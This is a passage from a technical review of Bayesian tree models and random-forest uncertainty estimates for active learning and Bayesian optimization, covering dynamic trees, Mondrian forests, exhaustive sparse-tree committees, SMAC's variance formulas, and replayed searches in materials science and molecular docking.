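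The paper contains no active learning experiments, and the additive model's gains in accuracy over forests are small. On 42 datasets, Chipman and colleagues divided each method's error by the lowest error that any method achieved on the same split. The median ratio was 1.053 for tuned forests, 1.055 for the additive model with default settings and 1.037 after tuning. In a drug discovery task, the forest ranked active compounds best, with an AUC of 0.768 against 0.748 for the tuned additive model. Any benefit from replacing a forest with this model would therefore have to come mainly from better queries.

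### Trees that change with each label

*Dynamic Trees for Learning and Design* (Taddy, Gramacy and Polson, 2009) develops a Bayesian tree model for choosing data one point at a time. The model uses the same prior on tree shape, but each posterior sample is a single tree that predicts the whole label.

Markov chains had already provided samples of single trees, but they tended to get stuck. To reach an equally good tree with a different first split, a chain has to remove most of its current splits and pass through many poor trees on the way. Taddy, Gramacy and Polson instead keep about 1,000 trees and update all of them when a label arrives:

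1. Resample the trees with replacement, giving each a weight proportional to the probability it assigned to the new label.
2. In each resampled tree, find the leaf that contains the new example. Leave it alone, remove the split above it, or split it at a random threshold on a random feature. Choose among these three options in proportion to the prior times the likelihood.

The first step applies Bayes' rule to the existing trees. The second can add thresholds that no tree had before, which only regrowing the forest could do in the earlier four-label example. Leaf probabilities never reach 0 or 1, so a surprising label makes a tree less likely to survive but does not rule it out. With two classes, for example, a leaf that holds a single A gives A a probability of 0.75.

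The random thresholds matter too. Any threshold in a gap between two labelled examples fits the data equally well. Drawing it uniformly represents this uncertainty, because different trees place the change in the function at different points in the gap. If thresholds had to coincide with observed inputs, all the trees could place the change at the same point.

The researchers compared two acquisition scores. One selects the input with the highest predictive variance. The other selects the input whose label should most reduce the predictive variance averaged over all inputs, so its aim resembles EPIG's. For a tree that predicts a constant in each leaf, a new label in a leaf with n examples reduces the variance at every input in that leaf by

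v / (n(n + 1))

where v is the estimated variance of labels in the leaf, and it changes nothing elsewhere. The reduction is v/30 with 5 examples and v/420 with 20. A noisy region therefore stops attracting queries once it has enough labels, whereas the spread of fully grown trees stays high there.

Taddy and colleagues tested both scores on two noisy functions. The first has one input and started with 10 labels, followed by 40 queries. The second has two inputs and started with 20 labels, followed by 55 queries. The table gives root mean squared errors, averaged over 30 repetitions for the first function. "Static" trees are the older kind, refitted with a Markov chain after every label:

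| Model | One input, variance reduction | One input, highest variance | Two inputs, variance reduction | Two inputs, highest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, linear leaves | 0.076 | 0.099 | 0.0094 | 0.0074 |
| Dynamic, constant leaves | 0.162 | 0.225 | 0.0073 | 0.0100 |
| Static, linear leaves | 0.219 | 0.246 | 0.0243 | 0.0162 |
| Static, constant leaves | 0.160 | 0.196 | 0.0118 | 0.0113 |
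| Static, Gaussian process in each leaf | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.0085 | 0.0058 |

A design that spread its points evenly had an error of 0.125 on the first function and 0.036 on the second. Trees with constant leaves did worse than this design on the first function, whichever score they used. Every tree model beat it on the second function, where all the activity is in one corner.

Static and dynamic trees with linear leaves use similar priors, but the static trees' errors were two to three times as large in all four columns. A model with an explicit posterior therefore also needs a sampler that explores it well. Forests avoid this difficulty because they grow every tree from scratch.

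On the first function, the form of the leaves had an equally large effect. An ordinary regression forest has constant leaves, so some of its errors would remain even with a perfect posterior over such trees. A separate prediction test on 200 random examples with five features also suggests this. The average error was 2.32 for the forest and 2.46 for dynamic trees with constant leaves, compared with 0.92 for dynamic trees with linear leaves and 0.94 for the additive model of Chipman and colleagues. The active learning comparison did not include a forest.

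### Split times and distance from the data

An ordinary forest's spread stays constant beyond its outermost thresholds. The Mondrian forest solves this problem by building distance into the trees. Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2015), in *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters*, grow each tree as follows:

1. Find the smallest box that contains the node's training inputs, and let L be the sum of its side lengths.
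2. Draw a waiting time from an exponential distribution with mean 1/L. Adding it to the parent's split time gives this node's split time.
3. Choose a feature with probability proportional to the length of its side, and a threshold uniformly along that side.
4. Repeat in both new nodes until a node has fewer than a set number of examples, 10 in most of the regression experiments.

Each split applies only inside its box. An input that lies outside may branch off before the split happens, with probability

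1 − exp(−Δη)

where Δ is the waiting time and η is the input's distance outside the box, added up over features. If it branches off, its prediction comes from a broader average higher in the tree. At the root, that average is close to the prior, which has the mean of all labels and a large variance.

Averaging over the waiting time gives a simple formula for the probability of branching off at the root, η/(L + η). For the earlier example with 20 noise-free labels between 0.05 and 1, L is 0.95:

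| Input | Standard deviation between trees, ordinary forest | Average probability of branching off at the root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

The researchers first rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, because distance requires a common scale. The ordinary forest's trees disagree by the same amount at 1.1 and at 10, but the Mondrian forest's predictions move steadily towards the prior.

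On data with two features, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the Mondrian forest's variance rose smoothly with distance from the training inputs, while the ordinary forest's stayed low in regions without data. They also trained both forests on 700,000 examples to predict flight delays. A nominal 90% interval contained about 90% of outcomes for the Mondrian forest and 83% for the ordinary forest. The ordinary forest was more accurate, with a root mean squared error of 24.1 against 26.6.

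The Mondrian forest isn't a posterior over trees either. The algorithm chooses splits without using the labels, so the tree structures are draws from a prior, and every tree has equal weight however badly it fits. Only the predictions within each tree are Bayesian. Because the splits don't depend on the labels, irrelevant features hurt the model's performance. If 2 of 20 features matter and all have the same range, about 90% of the early splits are on irrelevant features.

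The treatment of noise is another weakness for active learning. The researchers set the noise variance to a fraction of the total label variance, 2/(K + 2), instead of estimating it from the data. K is twice the number of training examples, up to a limit of 2,000. With 100 examples, this sets the noise at about 1% of the variance. If the real share is 50%, the model will treat most of the noise as learnable, much as fully grown trees do.

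In an optimization test, the Mondrian forest came within 0.002 of the maximum of a standard function with two inputs. SMAC, a tuning program that uses a random forest, fell short by 0.257. But SMAC also used a different rule for choosing points and picked half of them at random, so the gap cannot be attributed to the trees alone.

### A guarantee for random trees

Goetz, Tewari and Zimmerman prove in *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Regression Using Purely Random Trees* (NeurIPS 2018) that active learning with one Mondrian tree can beat choosing points to label at random. They grow the tree before seeing any labels, then decide how many labels each leaf should get. Their method does not use disagreement between trees.

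Because the tree does not depend on the labels, its error has two separate parts. One is the error of the best constant prediction in each leaf, which no choice of labels can change. The other comes from estimating those constants:

Σₖ pₖσₖ²/nₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the pool in leaf k, nₖ is the number of labels in that leaf, and σₖ² is the variance of labels within it. This variance includes both noise and real changes in the function. For a total of n labels, the sum is smallest when nₖ is proportional to √pₖ σₖ.

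Suppose that two leaves each hold half the pool, and that their labels have standard deviations of 1 and 3. The possible allocations compare as follows:

| Rule | Share of labels in the calm leaf | Share in the variable leaf | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 10/n |
| Proportional to standard deviation | 25% | 75% | 8/n |
| Proportional to variance | 10% | 90% | 10/n |

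The best rule lowers the error by 20%. Allocating labels in proportion to the variance is no better than random choice here, and favoring the variable leaf more strongly would be worse. An ordinary forest that always queries where the spread is largest can easily favor that leaf too strongly, because new labels do not reduce the part of the spread that comes from noise.

The example also explains why the dynamic trees' variance reduction score works well. Adding a label to leaf k lowers the sum by pₖσₖ²/(nₖ(nₖ + 1)), the same expression as the score summed over the inputs in the leaf. For a fixed tree, querying one label at a time by this score leads to the best allocation, except for rounding and errors in the estimated variances.

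Goetz and colleagues show that, if the leaf variances are known, the best allocation always has a lower expected error than random choice. In practice, the variances have to be estimated from a first round of labels, and a second round then corrects the allocation. For normally distributed labels, they bound the error that the estimates add, but when there are many features, the bound is useful only with very large samples.

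The guarantee concerns a constant factor, meaning that active learning lowers the whole error curve by some percentage. Earlier work had shown that active learning cannot make the error fall at a faster rate for functions whose slope is bounded. With d features and n labels, the squared error falls in proportion to n^(−2/(2+d)) with or without active learning, so with 10 features, halving it takes about 64 times as many labels.

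In experiments that used half the budget in the first round, the allocation always helped when a Mondrian tree made the final predictions. The gains were smaller on wine ratings and chemical reaction energies, where training on the chosen labels made an ordinary decision tree slightly worse but improved forests. Allocating in proportion to the variance was sometimes worse than random choice, as in the example.

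A single random tree may also have leaves without labels, where it can only return a default value. According to *Optimal Sampling Density for Nonparametric Regression* (2021), this is the tree's main shortcoming, and a forest greatly reduces the problem because it needs the default only where the leaves of all its trees are empty. Goetz and colleagues prove their results for a single tree and leave ensembles to future work.

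For ordinary forests, these results support measuring variance within sufficiently large leaves and dividing it by the number of labels. They guarantee nothing about the spread between trees, and they do not apply when the labels influence the splits.

### Random thresholds in an oversampled forest

Kim and Choi looked for a smaller change that would make a forest behave more like a Gaussian process. They fitted seven models to five noisy points on a sine curve. Besides a Gaussian process and an ordinary forest, these were:

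- extremely randomized trees, which choose thresholds at random;
- the additive model of Chipman and colleagues;
- a Mondrian forest;
- NGBoost, a boosting method that predicts a mean and a variance;
- their own "BwO" forest, short for bagging with oversampling.

Their forest differs from a standard one in two ways. Each bootstrap sample has four times as many draws as there are examples, and each threshold is a random value between the smallest and largest input in the node. With five examples, a normal bootstrap sample contains 3.4 distinct examples on average, while an oversampled one contains 4.9. The trees therefore fit nearly all the data, and their predictions differ mainly between labelled points.

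The earlier four-label example shows why this could help. The classes change somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If a tree sees all four labels and draws its thresholds uniformly, the one that separates the classes is equally likely to be anywhere in that gap, exactly as in the correct posterior. With four-fold oversampling, about 98% of trees see both labels next to the gap:

| Input | Correct BALD | Ordinary bagged trees | Oversampled trees with random thresholds |
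|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38, where the class is certain | 0 bits | 0.82 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 0.49, inside the gap | 0.99 bits | 0.82 bits | 0.99 bits |

To compare the models on the sine curve, Kim and Choi measured each one's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Gaussian process, which is zero when two predictive distributions are identical. They repeated the comparison with 50 points on the sine curve and with 10 points on a cubic curve:

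| Model | Sine, 5 points | Sine, 50 points | Cubic, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BwO forest | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| NGBoost | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Additive trees | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mondrian forest | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary forest | 1.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ordinary forest's problem appeared only with five points. In the other two cases, it was at least as close to the Gaussian process as the BwO forest was. A single set of five noisy points is weak evidence, although active learning often starts with datasets of about that size. Extremely randomized trees did almost as well as the BwO forest on the five points, which suggests that the random thresholds matter more there than the oversampling.

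Kim and Choi blame the ordinary forest's failure on its locally constant variance. This can't be the whole explanation, because every finite set of trees with constant leaves, including theirs, has the same property.

The useful difference is the number of distinct thresholds. An ordinary tree places each threshold halfway between two of its training inputs, so five inputs allow only 10 thresholds, however many trees are grown. With random thresholds, 100 trees can have 400 distinct thresholds, and 1,000 trees can have 4,000. The variance is still a step function, but its steps shrink as the forest grows, and it approaches a smooth curve.

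Kim and Choi also attribute the Mondrian forest's poor fit to bootstrapping and list the additive model as using bagging, but neither model uses bootstrapping or bagging in its original form. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues grow every tree of the Mondrian forest on all the data, and each posterior sample in Chipman and colleagues' additive model depends on all the labels. Kim and Choi used other people's software for both models, so the models' poor results on the five points may be due to that software or its settings.

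Random thresholds do not remove label noise from the spread of the trees' predictions. If the function is flat and the labels have noise variance s, then at an input halfway between two labelled ones, half the trees return the left label and half return the right, so the expected variance between trees is s/2. Adding more labels moves the two neighbours closer together but does not reduce this variance. At a labelled input, nearly every tree returns that input's label, so the spread is close to zero even if the label is a noisy outlier.

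Kim and Choi's main experiments tested optimization on six smooth test functions, two problems with 24 or 25 yes-or-no inputs, and four tasks of choosing and tuning a classifier. They repeated each experiment 10 times, starting each run with five evaluations. The BwO forest generally did better than the other tree models. The ordinary forest did best on one of the yes-or-no problems, which concerned food contamination, and Kim and Choi say that it or the Mondrian forest can be the better choice in some cases. A good optimizer concentrates its evaluations near the best value, so these results don't show that the same forest would choose good points to label when the goal is to predict well everywhere.

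### All the sparse trees that fit nearly as well

The most direct test for active learning comes from *REALITrees* (2026), where Nguyen and colleagues replace random trees with an exhaustive list. They score each tree by

L = share of training labels it gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

and keep every tree whose score is at most 1 + ε times the lowest. This collection is called the Rashomon set. A recent search algorithm makes it possible to list all its members for small trees, often more than 100,000. One version of the method gives the trees equal weight, and the other weights each tree by exp(−βL). Both versions query the example with the highest entropy of the weighted votes.

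These weights can be read as a posterior. If each label is wrong with probability q, a tree's likelihood after n labels is proportional to exp(−βe), where e is its error rate and β = n ln((1 − q)/q). For q = 0.1, β should be 44 after 20 labels and 439 after 200. The researchers instead chose β once, using the first 20 labels, so their weights do not sharpen with more labels as a posterior would.

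In practice the weights hardly mattered. For one dataset, the set contained 170,318 trees and the effective number of trees was 170,315.6; the two numbers would be the same if all the weights were equal. The committee therefore differs from a forest mainly in which trees it contains.

#### Synthetic tests

The researchers first used data with 20 binary features, only two of which affected the label. The label was 1 if exactly one of those two features was 1. They ran each setting 25 times and compared the exhaustive committees with forests of 100 trees.

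This rule is especially hard for a forest. Splitting on either relevant feature alone leaves both groups evenly mixed, so the Gini impurity does not fall. A greedy algorithm therefore can't distinguish the two relevant features from the 18 irrelevant ones until it has split on one of the relevant ones. The exhaustive search avoids this problem because it scores whole trees. Nguyen and colleagues say they designed the problem to challenge standard ensembles, so their method's advantage here partly reflects the weakness of greedy growth.

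With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, the exhaustive committees reached their highest accuracy nearly 100 queries before the forests did. With 45% flipped, all methods did about equally well.

They then replaced some of the labels with those of a linear rule, which small trees approximate badly. When all labels followed the linear rule, every tree committee did worse than random choice, though the exhaustive committees still beat the forests. Trees can all share the same wrong shape, and labels queried where they disagree then do not correct it. A better-founded distribution over trees does not help when no tree of the permitted size is close to the true rule.

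A smaller test had 100 examples and a rule based on three features. All the tree committees again started out worse than random selection, and the exhaustive ones started out worse than the forests. As the researchers added irrelevant features, the exhaustive committees recovered better than the forests.

#### Twenty real datasets

On 20 benchmark datasets, the weighted exhaustive committee was up to 0.045 more accurate than a standard forest committee. Its largest gain over a forest committee with trees weighted by their fit was 0.031, so a user can get some of the benefit by weighting the forest's trees.

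The exhaustive committees typically needed less than half as many labels as random choice to reach 70%, 80% or 90% of the possible improvement in accuracy. Forest committees did as well on some datasets, but on others they needed more than twice as many labels as random choice. Avoiding such failures may matter more to a user than the gain in average accuracy.

However, several datasets leave little room for improvement. In one of them, the largest class makes up 99.7% of the 306 examples, according to the paper's table, so only one example belongs to the other class. Measuring when a learner achieves 90% of the improvement means little on that dataset.

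Unlike most forest experiments, the study trained the same kind of final model on each committee's chosen labels, so differences in accuracy reflect the labels. But that model was a single tree with a depth of at most five. The exhaustive committee consists of similar trees, so it may have chosen labels that suit such a tree particularly well. The result could differ if a forest or a neural network made the final predictions.

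Nguyen and colleagues also limited the trees in the forest committees to a maximum depth of 3 or 5, rather than using default forests. They chose the depth using the first 20 labels and applied the chosen settings to all the methods. This makes the comparison even-handed, but 20 labels are a weak basis for the choice, and settings that suit an exhaustive list of trees may not suit a forest. The study therefore shows that a forest of shallow trees can be a poor committee when a shallow tree makes the predictions. It does not show how much a default forest that makes its own predictions would gain.

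### The price of a better committee

Most of these committees take more computation than a forest, but some take less:

| Committee | Work after a new label |
|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | grow 100 trees |
| Additive trees, typical settings | make 240,000 small tree updates (200 trees, 1,200 passes) |
| Dynamic trees | reweight 1,000 trees and change each near one leaf |
| Mondrian forest | extend each tree along one path |
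| BwO forest | grow 100 trees on samples four times as large |
| Exhaustive sparse trees | list up to about 200,000 trees |

The Mondrian forest can be updated in this way because extending a tree gives the same distribution as regrowing it from scratch. Nguyen and colleagues report that a whole experiment on the real datasets took a median of about 4,900 seconds with the exhaustive method and about 500 with the forest committees. On the largest dataset, which has 10,459 examples, the weighted version took 19 hours and the forests took about seven.

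The BwO forest is easy to try because its implementation uses scikit-learn's own trees and needs no prior or Markov chain. Extremely randomized trees, which already draw their thresholds at random, are even easier. A user with clean labels and a small starting set has a good reason to test either one against the default forest. If the labels are noisy, the noise is the more serious problem, and the dynamic trees' variance reduction score addresses it by dividing the noise by the number of labels already collected.

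## Records from algorithm tuning, materials and chemistry

Engineers and chemists often use forests to find the best candidate, such as the strongest steel or the fastest settings for a program, rather than to train an accurate model. A search succeeds once it finds a good candidate, even if its model is wrong about nearly all the others. A greedy search, which ignores uncertainty and tests whatever the forest predicts to be best, can also succeed. Success is therefore only partial evidence that the forest's uncertainty estimates are good. The most useful records compare searches that use the same forest with and without those estimates.

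Most of these searches combine a candidate's predicted value with its uncertainty. A common score is expected improvement, the average amount by which the candidate would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. The size of the between-tree spread affects such scores, whereas only the order of the spreads matters when a score uses the spread alone. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.05 between trees, the spread was 0.95 and the variance of the forest's prediction was 0.05. If the forest predicts that a candidate will fall one unit short of the best result, and predictions are Gaussian, the candidate's expected improvement is about 0.08 with a variance of 0.95 but less than a millionth with a variance of 0.05. A search that uses the spread may therefore test many candidates that the forest's prediction and its variance give good reason to reject.

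### Tuning algorithms with SMAC

SMAC searches for settings that make other programs run faster. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, in *Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration*, introduced it in 2011. One of the programs they tuned was CPLEX, a commercial optimization solver with 76 settings. SMAC repeats four steps:

1. Train a forest of 10 trees on the logarithms of the runtimes measured so far.
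2. Search for settings with high expected improvement, using the mean and variance of the trees' predictions.
3. Alternate these settings with randomly chosen ones.
4. Run each new choice on the same problems as the current best, and drop it as soon as its average falls behind.

Ten trees give a rough estimate of a variance. If their predictions are Gaussian, the estimate has a standard deviation of 47% of the true value. SMAC's third step gives some protection because it tests at least one random setting in every round. If the number of possible settings is finite, SMAC will eventually find the best one even if the forest's uncertainty estimates are useless.

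Hutter and colleagues also built a version without a forest, which picks all its settings at random but keeps the fourth step. They compared the two in 17 scenarios, with 25 runs of each. The table shows how much lower the median runtime was with SMAC's settings:

| Program | Number of settings | Scenarios | Reduction compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPS | 4 | 8 | 0–12% |
| SPEAR | 26 | 7 | 0–10% |
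| CPLEX | 76 | 2 | 48% and 57% |

The forest helped most with CPLEX, where random choice is unlikely to find a good combination of settings. But the random version lacks both the forest's predictions and its uncertainty, so comparing it with SMAC doesn't show how much each contributed. A comparison with a greedy version of SMAC, which uses only the predictions, would have shown this.

### SMAC's two variance formulas

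The first version of SMAC used the ordinary between-tree variance. With K trees, where μₖ is the prediction of tree k and μ is their average, this is

σ² = (1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − μ)²

*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) also stores the variance σₖ² of the training labels in each leaf and adds its average over the trees:

σ² = (1/K) Σₖ σₖ² + (1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − μ)²

This is the law of total variance, with the forest treated as an equal mixture of its trees. Van Hoof and Vanschoren (2021) report in *Hyperboost* that later versions of SMAC adopted the second formula.

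Suppose four trees predict log runtime at two settings. At setting A, two trees predict 1 and two predict 3, and the labels within each leaf are identical. At setting B, every tree predicts 2, but half the labels in its leaf are 1 and half are 3.

| Setting | Variance within leaves | Variance between trees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The 0.01 for setting A is a minimum the method imposes. Without it, a leaf with a single label would have zero variance, as if the next runtime were certain.

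The revised formula suits predicting a program's runtime. At setting B, the first formula gives a variance of zero, although the log runtime of the next run could easily be 1 or 3. The second formula includes this variation. Including it also matters because the revised forest trains each tree on all the data, without a bootstrap. Trees that make the same splits then give identical predictions, so the between-tree variance is zero however widely the labels in the leaves vary.

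The first formula distinguishes the settings better when we are choosing which to label next, because the total variance is almost the same for both. A label at A would show which pair of trees is right, but we would learn little from another label at B if the variation there comes from random differences between runs. Expected improvement has a similar problem when it uses the total variance, because one lucky run at B would not mean that B has a lower average runtime.

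Adding the variance within leaves also cancels the benefit of larger leaves. In the earlier flat region with noise variance 1 and 20 equally weighted neighbours, the expected values are:

| Examples in each leaf | Between trees | Within leaves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Larger leaves reduce the noise in the between-tree variance, but the second formula adds all of it back. In real data, some of the variation within a leaf comes from true differences between its settings. More labels could reveal these differences, but the leaf variance alone cannot separate them from noise. With one example per leaf, the formula adds 0.01 everywhere, which does not change a ranking by variance.

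Current software packages use different formulas for uncertainty. SMAC's *Random forest pyrfr* switches off the law of total variance and requires at least three examples per leaf, so SMAC again uses the between-tree variance. Scikit-optimize's *Source code for skopt.learning.forest* adds the variance within leaves. DeepHyper, another tuning library, has a function that keeps the two parts separate. BayBE, a library for planning experiments, uses the mean and variance across trees and calls them the posterior mean and variance. Comparing results from these tools therefore requires checking which quantity each one reports as uncertainty.

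### A failure on noise-free functions

SMAC's developers, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, later tested it on noise-free continuous functions in *An Evaluation of Sequential Model-Based Optimization for Expensive Blackbox Functions* (2013). They found that forests did worse than Gaussian processes and attributed this to the forests' "poor extrapolation and uncertainty estimates". On a linear function with five inputs and a budget of 50 evaluations, SMAC came within 10⁻⁸ of the minimum in all 15 runs with a Gaussian process, but in only one of 15 with a forest.

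A linear function reaches its minimum at a corner of the permitted region. A forest's predictions and spread are constant beyond its outermost thresholds, so neither shows that moving closer to the corner would help. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* had already placed each threshold at random between neighbouring training values, which makes the variance increase with distance from the data, but only in the gaps between training examples and not beyond the last one.

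### Replaying searches for materials

Materials researchers often test a search method by hiding the labels in an existing dataset, as in the earlier active learning experiments, and counting how many measurements the method needs to find the best candidate.

Ling, Hutchinson and colleagues (2017), in *High-Dimensional Materials and Process Optimization using Data-driven Experimental Design*, used random forests for active learning on four datasets with 22 to 56 features. They estimated uncertainty by averaging the infinitesimal jackknife and the older jackknife, then added a term from a shallow tree to account for noise and missing features. Their estimate is therefore closer to a measure of uncertainty in the forest's prediction than to a measure of disagreement among its trees.

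Each search began with 10 random candidates. The researchers compared a greedy rule, a rule that chose the candidate most likely to beat the best so far, and a rule that chose the most uncertain candidate regardless of its predicted value. They also ran a Gaussian process method called COMBO. The table gives the average number of measurements needed to find the best candidate, over 30 runs for each forest rule:

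| Property | Candidates | Greedy | Most likely to improve | Most uncertain | COMBO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic deformation | 167 | 51 | 47 | 61 | 57 | 84 |
| Superconducting temperature | 546 | 98 | 73 | 52 | 80 | 273 |
| Thermoelectric performance | 195 | 37 | 32 | 29 | 38 | 98 |
| Steel fatigue strength | 437 | 28 | 24 | 86 | 27 | 219 |

All the methods beat random choice. The rule that combined predictions with uncertainty needed fewer measurements than the greedy rule in all four comparisons, but each difference was less than twice its standard error. Its advantage over COMBO was also too small to distinguish from noise.

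Choosing by uncertainty alone worked best for superconductors but took three times as long as the greedy rule for steel. Ling and colleagues explain that it works well when the best candidate is unlike the others, whereas the forest could predict steel strength accurately from few examples. If the estimated uncertainty tends to be higher where the critical temperature is higher, the rule would also favour good superconductors without using their predicted values, which may be another reason it worked well for them.

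Liang, Gongora and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Performance of Bayesian Optimization across Multiple Experimental Materials Science Domains*, tested the plain standard deviation across 50 trees. Their five datasets came from noisy laboratory experiments and contained 94 to 600 candidates with three to five features. For a property to be minimized, their main score was

score = −λ × predicted value + standard deviation

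where a smaller λ gives more weight to uncertainty.

The largest dataset describes 600 3D-printed structures, and the goal was to find 24 of the 30 toughest (80% of the top 5%). The forest needed about 30 measurements, as did a Gaussian process with a separate length scale for each feature. A Gaussian process with one length scale for all features needed about 90, and random choice would need about 480. Finding 24 of the toughest structures in about 30 measurements suggests that they have similar designs, so finding one makes the others easier to find.

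The forest and the better Gaussian process reached the goal at about the same time. They started from the same two measurements but chose almost entirely different structures in the first few rounds. By the time they reached the goal, about three quarters of their choices were the same, partly because both had to find most of the same 30 structures. Since two models can choose different experiments and still be equally successful, their success is weak evidence of which one estimates uncertainty better.

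More direct evidence comes from varying λ on the 3D-printed structures, where λ = 1 did better than values that put more weight on uncertainty. This fits the earlier result that the between-tree spread can greatly exceed the variance of the forest's prediction, but too much exploration can slow a search even when the uncertainty estimates are accurate.

On the other four datasets, the largest gains over random choice were two- to fivefold, compared with up to 16-fold for the 3D-printed structures. Liang and colleagues attribute this to earlier optimization campaigns, which had already chosen many of the measurements. Even a random choice from these pools therefore benefits from that work. When they built a similar pool from the 3D-printing data by running an optimizer first, the gain shrank too, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

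The *Roadmap on Data-Centric Materials Science* (2024) uses both kinds of model, with 24 features, to search for stiff crystals. It describes random forests as robust with many features but says their ensemble-based uncertainty does not represent epistemic uncertainty.

### Docking molecules with and without uncertainty

The clearest comparison comes from drug discovery, where docking programs simulate how a molecule fits into a protein and score how strongly it should bind. *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning* (Graff, Shakhnovich and Coley, 2020) ran searches on four libraries of molecules whose docking scores were already known. The forest had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 8. Each search started with a random batch of molecules, and the forest was then used to choose five more batches of the same size.

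They ran the same forest with five rules. Besides the greedy rule and expected improvement, these included an upper confidence bound, which adds two between-tree standard deviations to the predicted value, and a rule based on the probability of any improvement. The fifth, Thompson sampling, draws a random value for each molecule from a Gaussian with the forest's mean and variance and picks the highest draws. The table gives the percentage of the best scores that each rule found:

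| Molecules in the library | Share docked | Best scores sought | Greedy | Upper bound | Thompson sampling | Expected improvement | Probability of improvement | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,540 | 6% | 100 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 27.6 | 39.4 | 47.6 | 5.6 |
| 50,240 | 6% | 500 | 59.1 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 41.9 | 45.5 | 6.6 |
| 2.1 million | 2.4% | 1,000 | 84.3 | 68.2 | 74.1 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 2.6 |
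| 99.5 million | 1.2% | 50,000 | 45.5 | 24.4 | 40.8 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 1.2 |

The forest did far better than random choice under every selection rule, and always did best under the greedy rule, which ignores its uncertainty. On the largest library, expected improvement found only a third as many of the top molecules as the greedy rule did. That was still 12 times the rate of random choice, so reporting this result alone could easily have made the forest's uncertainty look useful.

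Graff and colleagues suggest that unreliable uncertainty estimates may explain these losses. They attribute Thompson sampling's poor result on the smallest library to large uncertainties and closely spaced predictions, so that chance largely determined which molecules had the highest draws. The size of the spread between trees could also explain the upper bound's losses. If the correlation between trees were 0.05, two between-tree standard deviations would equal almost nine standard deviations of the forest's own prediction. Trees with limited depth may be more strongly correlated, which would reduce the exaggeration.

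This version of Thompson sampling also discards information in the trees. It draws a separate value for each molecule, so two nearly identical molecules can get very different values. Treating the trees as posterior samples would instead mean picking one tree at random, testing the molecule it ranks highest, and repeating with other trees to fill the batch. The experiment did not include this method, so it does not rule out a benefit from using whole trees.

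With a neural network that reads the structure of each molecule, the upper bound beat the greedy rule on the largest library, finding 75.5% of the top scores against 67.1% after docking the same 1.2% of molecules. At half that budget, the greedy rule did better, with 52.0% against 47.1%. The network's uncertainty was a variance it had learned to predict for each score, which in principle describes noise in the label rather than a lack of knowledge. An improvement from adding uncertainty to a search therefore does not show that the uncertainty was epistemic.

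Much of the gain came from having a good predictive model. In the library of 2.1 million molecules, the network found 97.7% of the top scores when it chose molecules in five successive batches. When it was trained only once, on the first 8,400 random molecules, and chose the other 42,000 all at once, it still found 94.9%. The forest lost more when it chose only once, so it depended more on retraining between batches.

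### Whether low noise explains the successes

Success in the published searches is not concentrated where labels contain little noise, although in theory disagreement between trees is most informative there. SMAC did well with runtimes that vary between runs and problems, and the forests in Liang and colleagues' study did well with noisy laboratory data. On noise-free mathematical functions, forests performed worse than Gaussian processes. Docking scores also contain little noise, yet using the forest's uncertainty made those searches worse.

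In Ling and colleagues' study of four datasets, their combined rule also gave the smallest gain on the dataset without measurement noise, where the labels for magnetic deformation came from physics calculations. The rule needed 1.8 times fewer measurements than random choice there, compared with three to nine times fewer for the other properties. But the datasets also differ in size, features and how unusual the best candidate is, so noise may have little to do with this pattern.

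These results are consistent with the theory, which concerns how much a forest would learn from a new label. A forest can average away enough noise to predict which candidates are good, even when the disagreement among its trees is a poor guide to which labels it would learn most from. None of these studies tested the effect of noise, which would require adding noise in steps to the labels of one dataset and comparing a greedy search with one that uses the trees' spread at each noise level.

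The three studies in materials and chemistry also replayed existing data, so they avoided problems a laboratory would face, such as failed syntheses or a candidate list that misses the best material. Ling and colleagues point out that researchers tend to measure and publish promising materials, so such data contain few obviously bad candidates for a search to avoid. This can make a method look less useful than it would be on an unfiltered list.

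Unpublished failures bias the record in the opposite direction. A laboratory whose forest did no better than random choice has less reason to publish the result, and one that ran no random baseline may never discover that its forest added nothing. The average gain in published searches is therefore probably too high. Comparisons between rules that use the same forest are less affected by this bias, because a laboratory can publish a successful search whichever rule wins.
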